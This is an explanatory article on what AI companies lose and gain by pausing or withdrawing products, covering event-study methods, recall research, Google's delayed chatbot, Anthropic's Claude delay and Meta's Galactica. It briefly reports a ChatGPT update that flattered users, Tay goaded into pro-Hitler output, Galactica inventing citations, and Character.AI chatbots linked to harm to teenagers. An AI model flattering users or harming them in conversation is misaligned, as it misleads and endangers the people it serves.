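# What AI companies have lost, and gained, by pausing or withdrawing their products

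## How the cost of a pause is measured

Since 2020, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have several times stopped or held back their own products. Google kept its chatbots from the public for years, Meta took a science model offline within days of releasing it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both withdrawn models that customers were already using. The losses from such a step matter for AI safety policy because a company that expects to lose its customers and its technical lead by pausing has a reason to keep running a system it has doubts about. Shareholders, customers who built their work around the product, and outsiders whom it might have harmed would each assess the losses differently, and most of the available numbers concern the shareholders.

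### Kinds of stop

The word "pause" covers several quite different decisions.

- In a withdrawal, a company takes a product offline after the public or customers have begun to use it. Meta did this in November 2022 with Galactica, a language model for scientific writing.
- In a rollback, it replaces a released version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users.
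- A withheld release is a decision not to launch a model that already exists. Google had a capable chatbot in 2020 and offered none to the general public until 2023.
- A training pause halts or delays work on a new model while existing products stay on sale. Anthropic's delay of 30 November 2026 belongs here.
- A unilateral shutdown would mean one company switching off all its deployed AI systems while its rivals keep theirs running, for instance OpenAI closing ChatGPT and its developer services while Google carried on. No leading company has done this.

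Withdrawing a product can stop its revenue the same day. A pause in training does not affect current sales, but it may hurt the company later if its next model comes out after a rival's.

### What a company can lose and gain

Lost sales are the easiest part to see, since a business customer who pays by use stops paying when the service stops. Whether that customer comes back depends on the switching cost, which is the money, time and risk involved in moving to another supplier. Someone who chats with an assistant in a browser can move in minutes, whereas a firm that has built its own software around one model has to test a replacement before relying on it. Switching costs therefore help a company keep its customers during a short pause. After a long one, they may make it harder to win customers back, because those who have already switched will be reluctant to do so again.

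Other losses don't appear on an invoice. Developers learn where a model fails from users' complaints and corrections, which stop when nobody is using the product. Researchers who want the public to use their work may leave for an employer who will release it. The company's reputation can suffer if users take the pause as proof that the product was bad. Its share price can also fall before any customers leave, because investors price shares on the profits they expect in future years.

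The gains to set against this cost are avoided harm, trust from customers who see the company act, and less legal exposure. Legal exposure can be large. *Product recalls* (Bernon, Bastl and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that Merck's legal costs over Vioxx, a drug it withdrew, came to more than $7.7 billion. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices.

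Much of the avoided harm, though, would have fallen on people outside the company, and some evidence suggests that such harm barely shows up in its accounts. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies to report what a reasonable investor would consider important. The companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The study examined disclosures, not costs, so it cannot prove that the undisclosed harms cost the companies nothing. Still, a company's share price is probably a poor measure of the good that a pause does.

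### The event study

Economists estimate how news affects a company's value using a method called the event study. The method relies on investors absorbing news quickly and rationally, so that the share price shortly after an announcement already reflects their estimate of its long-run effect. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the usual procedure, which for a pause would run as follows.

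1. The researcher fixes the event, here the announcement of the pause, and an event window around it. The window often takes in the following day as well, to catch news that came out after the exchange had closed.
2. From an earlier stretch of trading, the estimation window, the researcher works out how the share normally moves with the market. MacKinlay gives the preceding 120 days as an example. The event days stay out of it, since they would distort the picture of what is normal.
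3. The researcher calculates the return that the share would have had on the event day if it had simply followed its usual pattern.
4. Subtracting this expected return from the actual one leaves the abnormal return.
5. A statistical test then compares the abnormal return with the share's ordinary day-to-day scatter.

In the most common version, the market model, the two formulas are:

expected return = α + β × market return

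abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move. Beta (β) measures how sensitive the share is to the market. With a beta of 1.2, a 1% fall in the market usually goes with a 1.2% fall in the share price.

An invented company has a market capitalisation (share price times number of shares) of $500 billion, an alpha of 0.02% a day and a beta of 1.2. It withdraws a chatbot on a day when the market falls by 0.5%, and its own shares fall by 4%. The expected return is 0.02% + 1.2 × (−0.5%), or −0.58%. The abnormal return is −4% − (−0.58%), or −3.42%, which is a loss of $17.1 billion on $500 billion. A headline would have reported a loss of $20 billion, but $2.9 billion of that would have been expected that day without the withdrawal.

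Whether the $17.1 billion loss can be distinguished from chance depends on the window over which it is measured. If the share's abnormal return on ordinary days has a standard deviation of 1.5%, the one-day fall is about 2.3 standard deviations, just past the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. If the window also includes the next day, when the market rises by 0.5% and the share by 1.5%, the expected return for that day is 0.62% and the abnormal return is +0.88%. The two-day total shrinks to −2.54%, or $12.7 billion. Because random variation accumulates over a longer window, that total is only about 1.2 standard deviations and is no longer statistically significant.

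By the same arithmetic, a one-day effect of less than about $15 billion can't be distinguished from noise for this company, so withdrawing a chatbot could cost it a great deal of money without the loss being detectable. Researchers normally deal with this by averaging over many events (MacKinlay's illustration uses 600 earnings announcements by 30 companies), but AI pauses are too few and too different from one another for that to help much.

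A newly listed company has no long trading history from which to estimate alpha and beta. Researchers then often set alpha to zero and beta to one, which amounts to subtracting the market's return from the stock's. In the invented case this gives a loss of $17.5 billion, close to the first answer. The two methods differ more on days when the market moves sharply, and MacKinlay advises using the shortcut only where necessary.

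### Separating the fault from the pause

Even a precise abnormal return may answer the wrong question. Companies seldom withdraw a product that works well. If the invented company took its chatbot down because it was giving dangerous medical advice, investors learned on one day that the product was faulty and that it was gone, and the price moved on both pieces of news. To find the cost of the pause alone, one would have to compare the company with itself, with the same fault on the same day, leaving the chatbot online. Nobody ever observes that company. What the event study gives is a sum:

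measured loss = loss from the fault + loss from pausing, given the fault

The $17.1 billion loss could be $12 billion from the fault and $5.1 billion from the pause. It could also be $20 billion from the fault, less $2.9 billion regained through the pause because investors were relieved to see the company act. Both explanations fit the same price chart, but only the second suggests that pausing helped. The online methods guide *Event Studies* notes that abnormal returns are descriptive, and that treating them as the effect of an event requires further assumptions. Alphabet lost value in February 2024 after its subsidiary Google paused Gemini's images of people, and Anthropic gained value in November 2026 around its training delay, but neither change alone measures the effect of a pause.

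If a fault becomes public on Monday and the company pauses the product on Thursday, Thursday's abnormal return is a better estimate of the pause's effect than if both happened on the same day. The estimate is still imperfect, because investors may have guessed by Tuesday that a pause was coming, and because they can infer from the pause how serious the company believes the fault to be.

Confounding events, meaning other news in the same window, also make the loss harder to measure. An earnings report or a rival's launch can easily move the share price more than the withdrawal of one product. AI news also affects the market benchmark, because it moves the shares of many companies at once. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a note from an economic consultancy, gives the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel that lifts its competitor AMD, and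 warns that such spillovers can distort the estimated abnormal return. In the invented case, if rivals' gains push the index up by 0.3 percentage points, the expected return rises by 0.36 points and the measured loss grows by $1.8 billion that has nothing to do with the company's own prospects.

Many AI companies have no share price to study. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, and 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. They left OpenAI and Anthropic out of their matched sample for this reason, although OpenAI had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. For private companies, researchers have to rely on user counts, reported revenue and funding-round valuations. These figures appear irregularly, often months apart, and reflect both the pause and everything else that happened in between.

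Selection also distorts the record, because companies mostly choose whether to pause. They tend to do it when the cost is low, because the product earns little, a substitute is ready, or no rival is close. A record made up of such cases understates what a pause would cost a company that could not afford one. Selection can also overstate the cost, since a company may stop because a fault is so bad that it has no real choice, and then the measured loss is large for reasons that have little to do with stopping. Which effect is larger has to be judged case by case.

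### Evidence from product recalls

Makers of cars, drugs and toys have recalled products often enough for researchers to average over hundreds of cases. These recalls are only loosely comparable to AI pauses, because a recalled car needs a dealer and a spare part, while a company can switch a model off and on from its own offices. But both raise the problem of separating the effect of the fault from the effect of the pause, which recall researchers have studied for decades.

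Researchers can test whether stopping early reassures investors by comparing companies that recall products early and voluntarily with companies that wait. *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (Chen, Ganesan and Liu, 2009) found that proactive recalls damaged a company's value more than passive ones did. Bernon and colleagues suggest that investors may take a prompt recall as a sign that the hazard, or its cost, is greater than they knew.

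The later study by Bernon and colleagues did not confirm Chen, Ganesan and Liu's finding that proactive recalls bring larger losses than passive ones. It covers 296 recalls from 2005 to 2014 in several industries, excluding private companies and any recall with another inside the event window. Over the three days around the announcement, the average abnormal return was −1.87%, an average loss of $362.6 million. The 98 proactive recalls averaged −1.1% and the 136 passive ones −2.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the study's standard errors, the gap of 1.4 points has an uncertainty of about 1.1 points. That is too weak to support Bernon and colleagues' proposal that investors penalize only passive recalls. *From Product Recalls to Recovery* (Sikdar, 2024) pooled earlier studies and found that voluntary recalls do usually bring a negative reaction, though its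 size varies by national culture.

The seriousness of the fault mattered much more than the manner of the recall. In the sample of Bernon and colleagues, companies lost an average of 6.7% when a defect could kill or severely injure, 1.1% when it threatened minor or temporary harm, and 0.5% when it merely broke a rule. Drug companies lost 4.6% on average and carmakers 0.8%. Severity must explain part of that gap, since a third of the drug recalls fell in the most dangerous class and fewer than 3% of the car recalls did. The length of the stop may also explain part of it, because a dealer can replace a car part quickly while a drug may stay off the market for a long time or for good. The losses were also very uneven. The median was only $55.7 million, and one company's fall of $37 billion accounts for about a third of the net total.

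A three-day window may be too short to show what acting early is worth. *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017) examined 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015 and measured both immediate abnormal returns and longer-run returns on the shares. The losses persisted, but according to Texas A&M University's summary of the work (2017), voluntary recalls and efforts to put things right afterwards reduced the long-run loss, contrary to their short-term effects. If the same holds for AI companies, the first days of trading after a pause would make it look worse than it later proves.

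The cost of a recall also depends on when rivals recall their products. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study of clustering in car recalls, found a stock-market penalty for the carmaker that recalls first and a benefit for those that follow soon after. The penalty grows with the time since the last cluster of recalls ended. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025), which used US recall data from 2010 to 2015, also found an advantage in waiting for competitors, though with diminishing returns. However, going first brought advantages in sales, so customers and investors may judge the same decision differently. A carmaker that recalls alone after a long quiet spell is probably the closest comparison in this literature to an AI company that stops while its rivals carry on, but it is not very close, because the carmaker usually goes on selling its other models. *Recall Campaign Timing*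 also found that a slow remedy hurts, but did not establish how long a company can leave a fault unresolved.

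## Google's delay in releasing a chatbot, 2020 to 2023

Google announced a chatbot, Meena, in January 2020, but did not let the public use one freely until March 2023. That month it opened Bard, its first general chatbot, nearly four months after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. No failure in a live product forced Google to hold back, so its delay isolates the effects of waiting better than most pauses do. The delay seemed to do Google little harm until ChatGPT appeared.

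### Meena, LaMDA and AI Test Kitchen

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other speaker had just said. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, while a reply about Roger Federer is both. Averaged over the two tests, Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the best of the older chatbots scored 56%.

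The score also correlated strongly with how well each version of Meena predicted the next word of a conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that a chatbot might reach a human-level score if they could improve those predictions. But the score rewarded replies that sounded right, whether or not they were true.

Google did not let anyone outside the company try Meena, its chatbot. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, a post on Google's research blog, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explained that Google was not releasing even a research demo because of problems with safety and bias. The team had wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, recalled that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. His account appears in *How Google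 became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Fox Business, that used current and former employees as sources.

Daniel De Freitas had started Meena as a side project. He was then joined by Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. The team rebuilt Meena with far more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, presented it at the company's developer conference in May 2021. The audience saw two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

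The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, according to Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*. It generated several possible replies, dropped those a filter marked as unsafe, consulted outside sources such as a search system, and returned the reply that ranked highest for quality. Thoppilan and colleagues also measured the share of replies supported by authoritative sources, among those that made claims about the world, and called this groundedness. Enlarging the model improved its conversation but did much less for safety and groundedness. Extra training on human ratings, together with the search tools, improved both, though LaMDA still fell short of human level on each.

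Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had become convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and by his account Google dropped the plan once that claim began to cause arguments inside the company. In August 2022, Google released an app called AI Test Kitchen to the public. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* describes it as a set of controlled demos in which users could interact with LaMDA only in structured scenarios. Google had also tried LaMDA in Google Assistant, its voice helper, which more than 500 million people used every month, but it kept those experiments internal.

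### The departure and return of Noam Shazeer

De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would transform how people searched the internet and used computers. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, tried to get the chatbot into Assistant, and later asked for a public demo. Executives repeatedly refused. When the two prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but would not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots that play famous or invented characters.

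In August 2024 Google took both founders back and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). Google was officially paying for the licence, but Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that most people inside the company regard Shazeer's return as the main reason for the payment. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin played a key part in the rehiring. He told a conference that the company had been too timid about releasing AI applications, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

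That $2.7 billion is the only cost of the delay with a dollar figure. It equals about 1% of Alphabet's 2022 revenue, and it probably overstates what the refusals cost, since the money also paid for technology and a second founder, and leading AI researchers had become far more expensive by 2024. It is also unclear whether a release would have kept Shazeer at Google. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) reported that he left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, when Google was selling its models to any paying customer.

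Another prominent researcher, John Jumper, announced his departure in the same few days, and Alphabet's shares then fell by as much as 7% in a day, according to Quartz (2026). The departures don't explain the whole fall, because SpaceX, the rocket and AI company in which Alphabet holds nearly 5%, dropped by about 10% the same day. Still, if investors value a few researchers at anything like that much, losing researchers over a withheld release can do a company serious harm, even if the harm never appears in its accounts.

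Character.AI's later history partly supports Google's caution. Families in several US states sued the company over harm to teenagers, at least one of whom had died by suicide after using its chatbots. Their lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. Google might have designed a safer product than Character.AI did, but it would have offered an early chatbot to a far larger audience, under the name of its search engine.

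### Why Google held back

At a company-wide meeting about a week after ChatGPT's launch, one of the most popular questions from Google's staff was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would do it more harm, because people have to be able to trust its answers. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and of moving "more conservatively than a small startup". CNBC reported these words, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reproduced them.

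Earlier events support this explanation, though an executive facing disappointed staff would have had reason to give it anyway. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and some Google employees had that episode in mind while they worked on Meena. In late 2020 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said that the company had fired her, which it denied. Lemoine's claim in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient caused Google's second public dispute about its language models before the public could use one.

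Dean also said that the technology was not ready for a broad rollout, and that factual errors mattered especially in anything resembling search. Thoppilan and colleagues had documented such errors ten months before ChatGPT's release, so Dean did not invent the problem to excuse the delay. People who had used tools built on LaMDA told the Wall Street Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

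But unreliability cannot fully explain the delay. ChatGPT also made things up, and Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA's technology, two months after the staff meeting. The company said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that given the excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA can hardly have become reliable between December and February. Google now had more to lose by waiting, so it lowered its standard for release.

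Another explanation is that Google feared for its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Wrong answers could make people trust search less, which was Dean's point, but even correct answers could reduce advertising revenue, because someone who has read a complete reply has little reason to click on an advertisement. Grant and Metz of The New York Times quoted Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, who said the company had "a business model issue". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, went further in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023), arguing that Google was only unwilling to undermine its existing revenue and had not been cautious at all.

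The evidence that Google delayed to protect its search business is thinner. Awadallah and Suleyman had both left Google and were building rival products by then. The employees who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said executives worried about the search business, but the danger they described was an embarrassing public demo. A fear of losing clicks also poorly explains Google's refusal to let outside researchers try Meena, since a few hundred academics using a research chatbot would not have noticeably reduced its advertising revenue.

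Google had several reasons to worry about releasing a chatbot and no strong reason to hurry, which is a more plausible explanation for the delay than fear of chatbots. An Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft sells workplace software, which a tool for writing and coding would plainly improve, while the benefit to Google was less clear.

Pichai returned to the subject in April 2026, on a podcast with the entrepreneur John Collison. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), Google had a working conversational AI but withheld it because its answers could be dangerous or inconsistent. Pichai attributed this to too little reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce the answers people rate highly. He also cited Google's high standard for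 anything connected with search.

Much of this later account agrees with what executives said in 2022, and the technical part is plausible, since Thoppilan and colleagues had used human ratings mainly to filter and rank LaMDA's replies. But in December 2022 Pichai and Dean talked about what a mistake would do to Google, whereas the later account is mostly about whether the product was good enough. Pichai also presented the late entry as a strategy and compared it to YouTube. That claim is easier to make once a company has caught up, and it fits poorly with Brin's remark about timidity and the alarm inside Google after ChatGPT's launch.

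### Anthropic's delay of Claude

Anthropic, a startup founded by former OpenAI researchers, also held back a chatbot. It had a first version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and delayed releasing it by about six months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. Anthropic had no search engine or famous brand to protect, so Dean's contrast between careful large companies and carefree startups doesn't hold for every startup.

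Amodei said that the delay had "real commercial consequences" but gave no figure. He was answering a question about whether Anthropic's talk of a mission was just marketing, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Nobody outside the company can check the claim. Anthropic had no listed shares and was not selling a chatbot at the time, so any loss would consist of users it never had. ChatGPT's early growth gives a rough upper limit on their number, but an unknown startup with a similar product might have attracted far fewer people.

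The delay was also meant to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI started one within months. A company that holds back alone can delay a race only until another company is ready, and Anthropic could not have known how soon that would be.

### ChatGPT and the Bard error

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Five days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had a million users. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that 100 million people used it in January 2023, two months after launch. By their estimate, TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number.

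Google's management declared a "code red", according to a New York Times report cited by Business Insider, and Pichai moved teams onto AI products. The group building a competitor reportedly had 100 days. Sissie Hsiao, who later ran the Gemini app, recalled being told "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz. The delay had saved Google less work than it might seem, since it now had to rush work it could have done gradually in 2021 and 2022.

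Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT's technology. In an advertisement, Bard answered a question about what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope. One of its answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a different telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters spotted the mistake on 8 February, just before Google streamed a presentation of its AI plans from Paris.

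Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day, Coulter and Bensinger (2023) reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. Its shares fell by as much as 9%. They closed at $99.37, according to ForkLog's *Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a chatbot error*. That was 7.7% below the previous close of about $107.60.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.1% that day. Subtracting that gives an abnormal return of about −6.6%, or a loss of roughly $86 billion. A full market model would give a somewhat different figure, but the fall would still be too large to attribute to ordinary daily variation.

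It is much harder to tell what investors were reacting to. The error alone probably doesn't explain an $86 billion fall in market value, though headlines treated it as the cause. A wrong answer about a telescope costs a company almost nothing, and if every such mistake were this expensive, no company could afford to launch a chatbot. Everyone who had used ChatGPT already knew that chatbots made these mistakes, and Microsoft's preview of the new Bing in the same week also contained errors.

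The delay alone doesn't explain the fall either. Investors had known since early December that OpenAI had a hugely popular chatbot and Google had none on offer, yet Alphabet's shares had risen by about 15% since the start of the year. The news on 8 February may have been that the delay would continue. At its presentation, Google did not say when or how it would bring Bard's technology to ordinary search, while Microsoft had already put ChatGPT's technology into a public version of Bing. Coulter and Bensinger attributed the fall to both the error and an event that "failed to dazzle".

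Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that Google seemed to have neglected putting its AI into search, and that its rush to catch up produced the embarrassing mistake in its advertisement. On this reading, the error mattered because it suggested that a company with years of lead time had not checked the advertisement. Google's employees seem to have viewed it similarly. Mollman (2023) reported that they questioned Pichai at a meeting in March, after what Mollman called a "demoralizing" demo.

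Luria's explanation fits the facts best, though one day's trading cannot prove it. The error and the disappointing presentation reached investors within the same morning, so even minute-by-minute prices might not separate their effects. Some investors also thought the market had overreacted. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management, which owned shares in both companies, said Bing was still a long way behind Google's search. So the $86 billion fall is best attributed to a badly managed late entry rather than to three years of caution. If Google had launched Bard in April with a careful demo, it would have been cautious for just as long, but the fall might never have happened.

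### The report of a postponement in December 2023

Later that year, investors could react to a delay that involved no public blunder. At the start of December 2023, the news site The Information reported that Google had postponed the launch of Gemini, its competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4, until January because the model did not reliably handle some non-English requests. On Monday 4 December, the next trading day, Alphabet's shares fell by about 2% and the S&P 500 by about 0.5%.

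The gap of 1.5 percentage points was worth around $25 billion for a company of Alphabet's size. It was less than a quarter of the abnormal fall in February, and a large technology share can easily move that much on a day without news. Other big technology companies also did worse than the index that Monday, so even less of the gap can be attributed to the postponement. Any reaction to the delay itself was too small to show clearly in the share price.

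Two days later Google unveiled Gemini after all, holding back only the largest version until the new year, and on 7 December Alphabet's shares rose by about 5%. The rise reflected the model's quality as well as its timing, so it does not show how much the delay had hurt the shares. But it suggests that investors will forgive a short wait if the product that follows is good. This wait of a few weeks was much shorter than Google's earlier delay, and the rise does not show how the shares would have responded to an announcement that Gemini was a year away.

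### Whether Google could have foreseen it

Suleyman, who had moved on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, argued in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that Google had the product first and could have changed the course of the AI boom by releasing it, but could not catch up once OpenAI had taken off. At least some people had seen that chatbots would matter. De Freitas and Shazeer had made much the same argument to Google while there was still time, and they believed it strongly enough to quit.

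Google could see that chatbots would matter without predicting that one would gain 100 million users in two months. When Adiwardana and Luong listed possible uses for Meena in 2020, they suggested practising foreign languages, making computers feel more human, and bringing film and video-game characters to life. They did not mention essays, computer code or office work, which made up much of ChatGPT's early appeal. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, which hardly suggests that it expected a mass-market product either. Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica only two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, so a large company watching its peers had little reason to think that going first would benefit it.

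Character.AI offers the best evidence of what LaMDA might have achieved. Its founders knew LaMDA better than anyone, used similar technology, and opened their service to the public in 2022 without needing Google's approval. It won a following but did not become as popular as ChatGPT. The comparison is imperfect because Character.AI was a startup that aimed at entertainment, while Google could have offered LaMDA to the 500 million people who used Assistant. Still, it suggests that Google needed more than the underlying model. ChatGPT was also a general helper that followed instructions well, and LaMDA would have required more work to become one.

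Google therefore probably lost the chance to be first through its caution, along with some of its best researchers and a year to build a product without pressure. It is less likely to have lost a ChatGPT of its own, because it had not yet made one. An earlier release would have let Google learn sooner from real users what was missing, and missing that chance to learn may be its largest loss, though nobody has measured it. Later events most clearly contradicted Suleyman's claim that OpenAI could not be caught. By December 2025 Google had recovered so far that Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in response to Google's Gemini 3 (Fortune, 2025).

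## Meta's withdrawal of Galactica, November 2022

Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientists, on an open website while Google was still limiting the public to a few structured demos of its own model, LaMDA. Meta took Galactica down two days later. Nobody paid for Galactica, so Meta had little to lose from the withdrawal except its reputation and what it might have learned from users. Thirteen days after the removal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which became popular with the public even though it also invented facts.

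### A model trained on scientific papers

Scientists publish far more than anyone can read. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) proposed that a language model could do better than a search engine, because it could learn from the literature and write the summary itself. The largest version had 120 billion parameters. The team trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of them from 48 million papers and most of the rest from computer code, reference works and scientific databases. They expected this carefully chosen collection to work better than the far larger collections of web text that other developers used, and went through it just over four times during training.

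Meta's approach mostly worked for technical knowledge. Given the names of 434 well-known equations, Galactica wrote 68.2% of them correctly, compared with 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, while Google's much larger PaLM scored 8.8%. A version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text scored 33.6%.

The same paper included the weaker results. On TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether a model gives true answers, Galactica scored 26%, ahead of two larger open models at 21% and 19%. All three scores were low, and Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad training data could not be the only reason models struggle with the test. They also gave Galactica passages from papers it had not seen and asked for the missing reference. In 36.6% of cases it named the reference that the passage's author had used, compared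 with 8.2% for the best search system tested. The other 63.4% of its answers were not necessarily all made up, because some may have been real papers on the same subject.

### Why it invented references

Training adjusts a language model's parameters so that it assigns a high probability to the words that actually come next. This can blend the contents of many documents, and the model keeps no library of the original papers. Galactica generated references the same way it generated other text. The team had put special markers around each citation in the training papers, with the cited paper's title and an author's surname between them. When a user wanted a reference, the model generated a title and surname piece by piece, without checking that the paper existed.

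If the model has a 95% chance of getting each word of a ten-word title right, it will produce the whole title correctly only about 60% of the time. At 90% per word, this drops to about 35%. The wrong titles will still look plausible, often with a real researcher's name attached, because the model has learned what titles look like and who writes on which subject.

Ross Taylor, who led the Galactica project, told Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the demo's "temperature", a setting that makes the model choose less likely words more often. This improved the prose but made the citations worse. Taylor therefore blames the invented references largely on implementation. That can only be part of the explanation, because the model often missed the right reference in the team's own tests.

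Galactica also tended to treat the premise of a prompt as true. When Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, asked about the largest working nuclear reactor made entirely of cheese, Galactica described a 160-megawatt reactor in France. The model had mainly learned to continue documents, and few scientific documents open with a claim and then explain that it is nonsense. Snoswell and Burgess wrote in The Conversation that published papers also lean towards positive results and certainty, so a model trained on them sounds very confident when it is wrong.

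### Two days online

Meta released Galactica on 15 November 2022 through Papers with Code, a research website it had bought in 2019. The announcement promised that the model could summarize academic literature, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that a user could type in text and get a paper with relevant references and formulas. According to The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier*, the website also advertised that Galactica could suggest citations.

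Scientists tried Galactica on subjects they knew. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found the answers wrong or biased in every case, although they "sounded right and authoritative". Vice reported that some of the papers Galactica cited did not exist but carried the names of real authors. The journalist Tristan Greene (2022) got it to write research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, one of which recommended the glass as a source of "dietary silicon". Yet the demo's filters blocked all results for "AIDS", "racism" and "queer theory".

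Critics worried more about how hard the errors were to spot than about the individual errors. Black warned of "an era of deep scientific fakes". The Algorithmic Bridge quoted the biologist Carl Bergstrom calling Galactica a "random bullshit generator". Snoswell and Burgess argued that if only an expert can check a summary, it is useless to the people who need it. They also said fake papers would add to the workload of already busy journal reviewers.

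Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. LeCun tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it," and added, "Happy?" He told Greene that it was the job of journalists and academics to avoid being fooled, and pointed him to the paper's section on toxicity, where Galactica had done better than other models. That section was accurate but did not address the complaint, because the test measured toxicity in short continuations of randomly chosen prompts, while Greene had deliberately asked for whole articles on harmful subjects.

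LeCun's accusation of misuse is fair for some of the crushed-glass prompts, but not for the ordinary questions. Shane asked for the maximum power of a room-temperature microwave laser, and Galactica's answer was about a billion times too high. It also gave the number of spacecraft flybys of Pluto as 17, when there has been only one.

Shane ran these tests after Meta closed its demo, using a smaller version of Galactica that another website hosted. This was possible because Meta had withdrawn only the demo. The company said it had "paused" the demo and that the models remained available to researchers, and in practice anyone could download them. The withdrawal therefore protected casual visitors, who might have trusted a website with Meta's name on it, but did little to stop anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers.

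Meta's reasons for withdrawing Galactica are uncertain. Joelle Pineau, then its vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company wanted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Taylor hinted to Lambert at another story, saying that it would astonish people but that he was not sure he could discuss it.

### What the withdrawal cost

Meta lost no revenue but may have lost a first customer. Taylor said the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor in which many scientists write their papers, to build a writing assistant that would supply citations on request. He did not say what became of the agreement or whether it involved money.

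The team also lost a source of data. It had launched early partly to learn what scientists would ask a language model, which would have helped with later training. Two days of heavy use provided some of this data, and Fortune (2023) reported that Meta defended the release as having produced useful feedback. But much of that feedback came from people trying to break the demo, so it probably taught Meta more about failures than about scientists' everyday needs.

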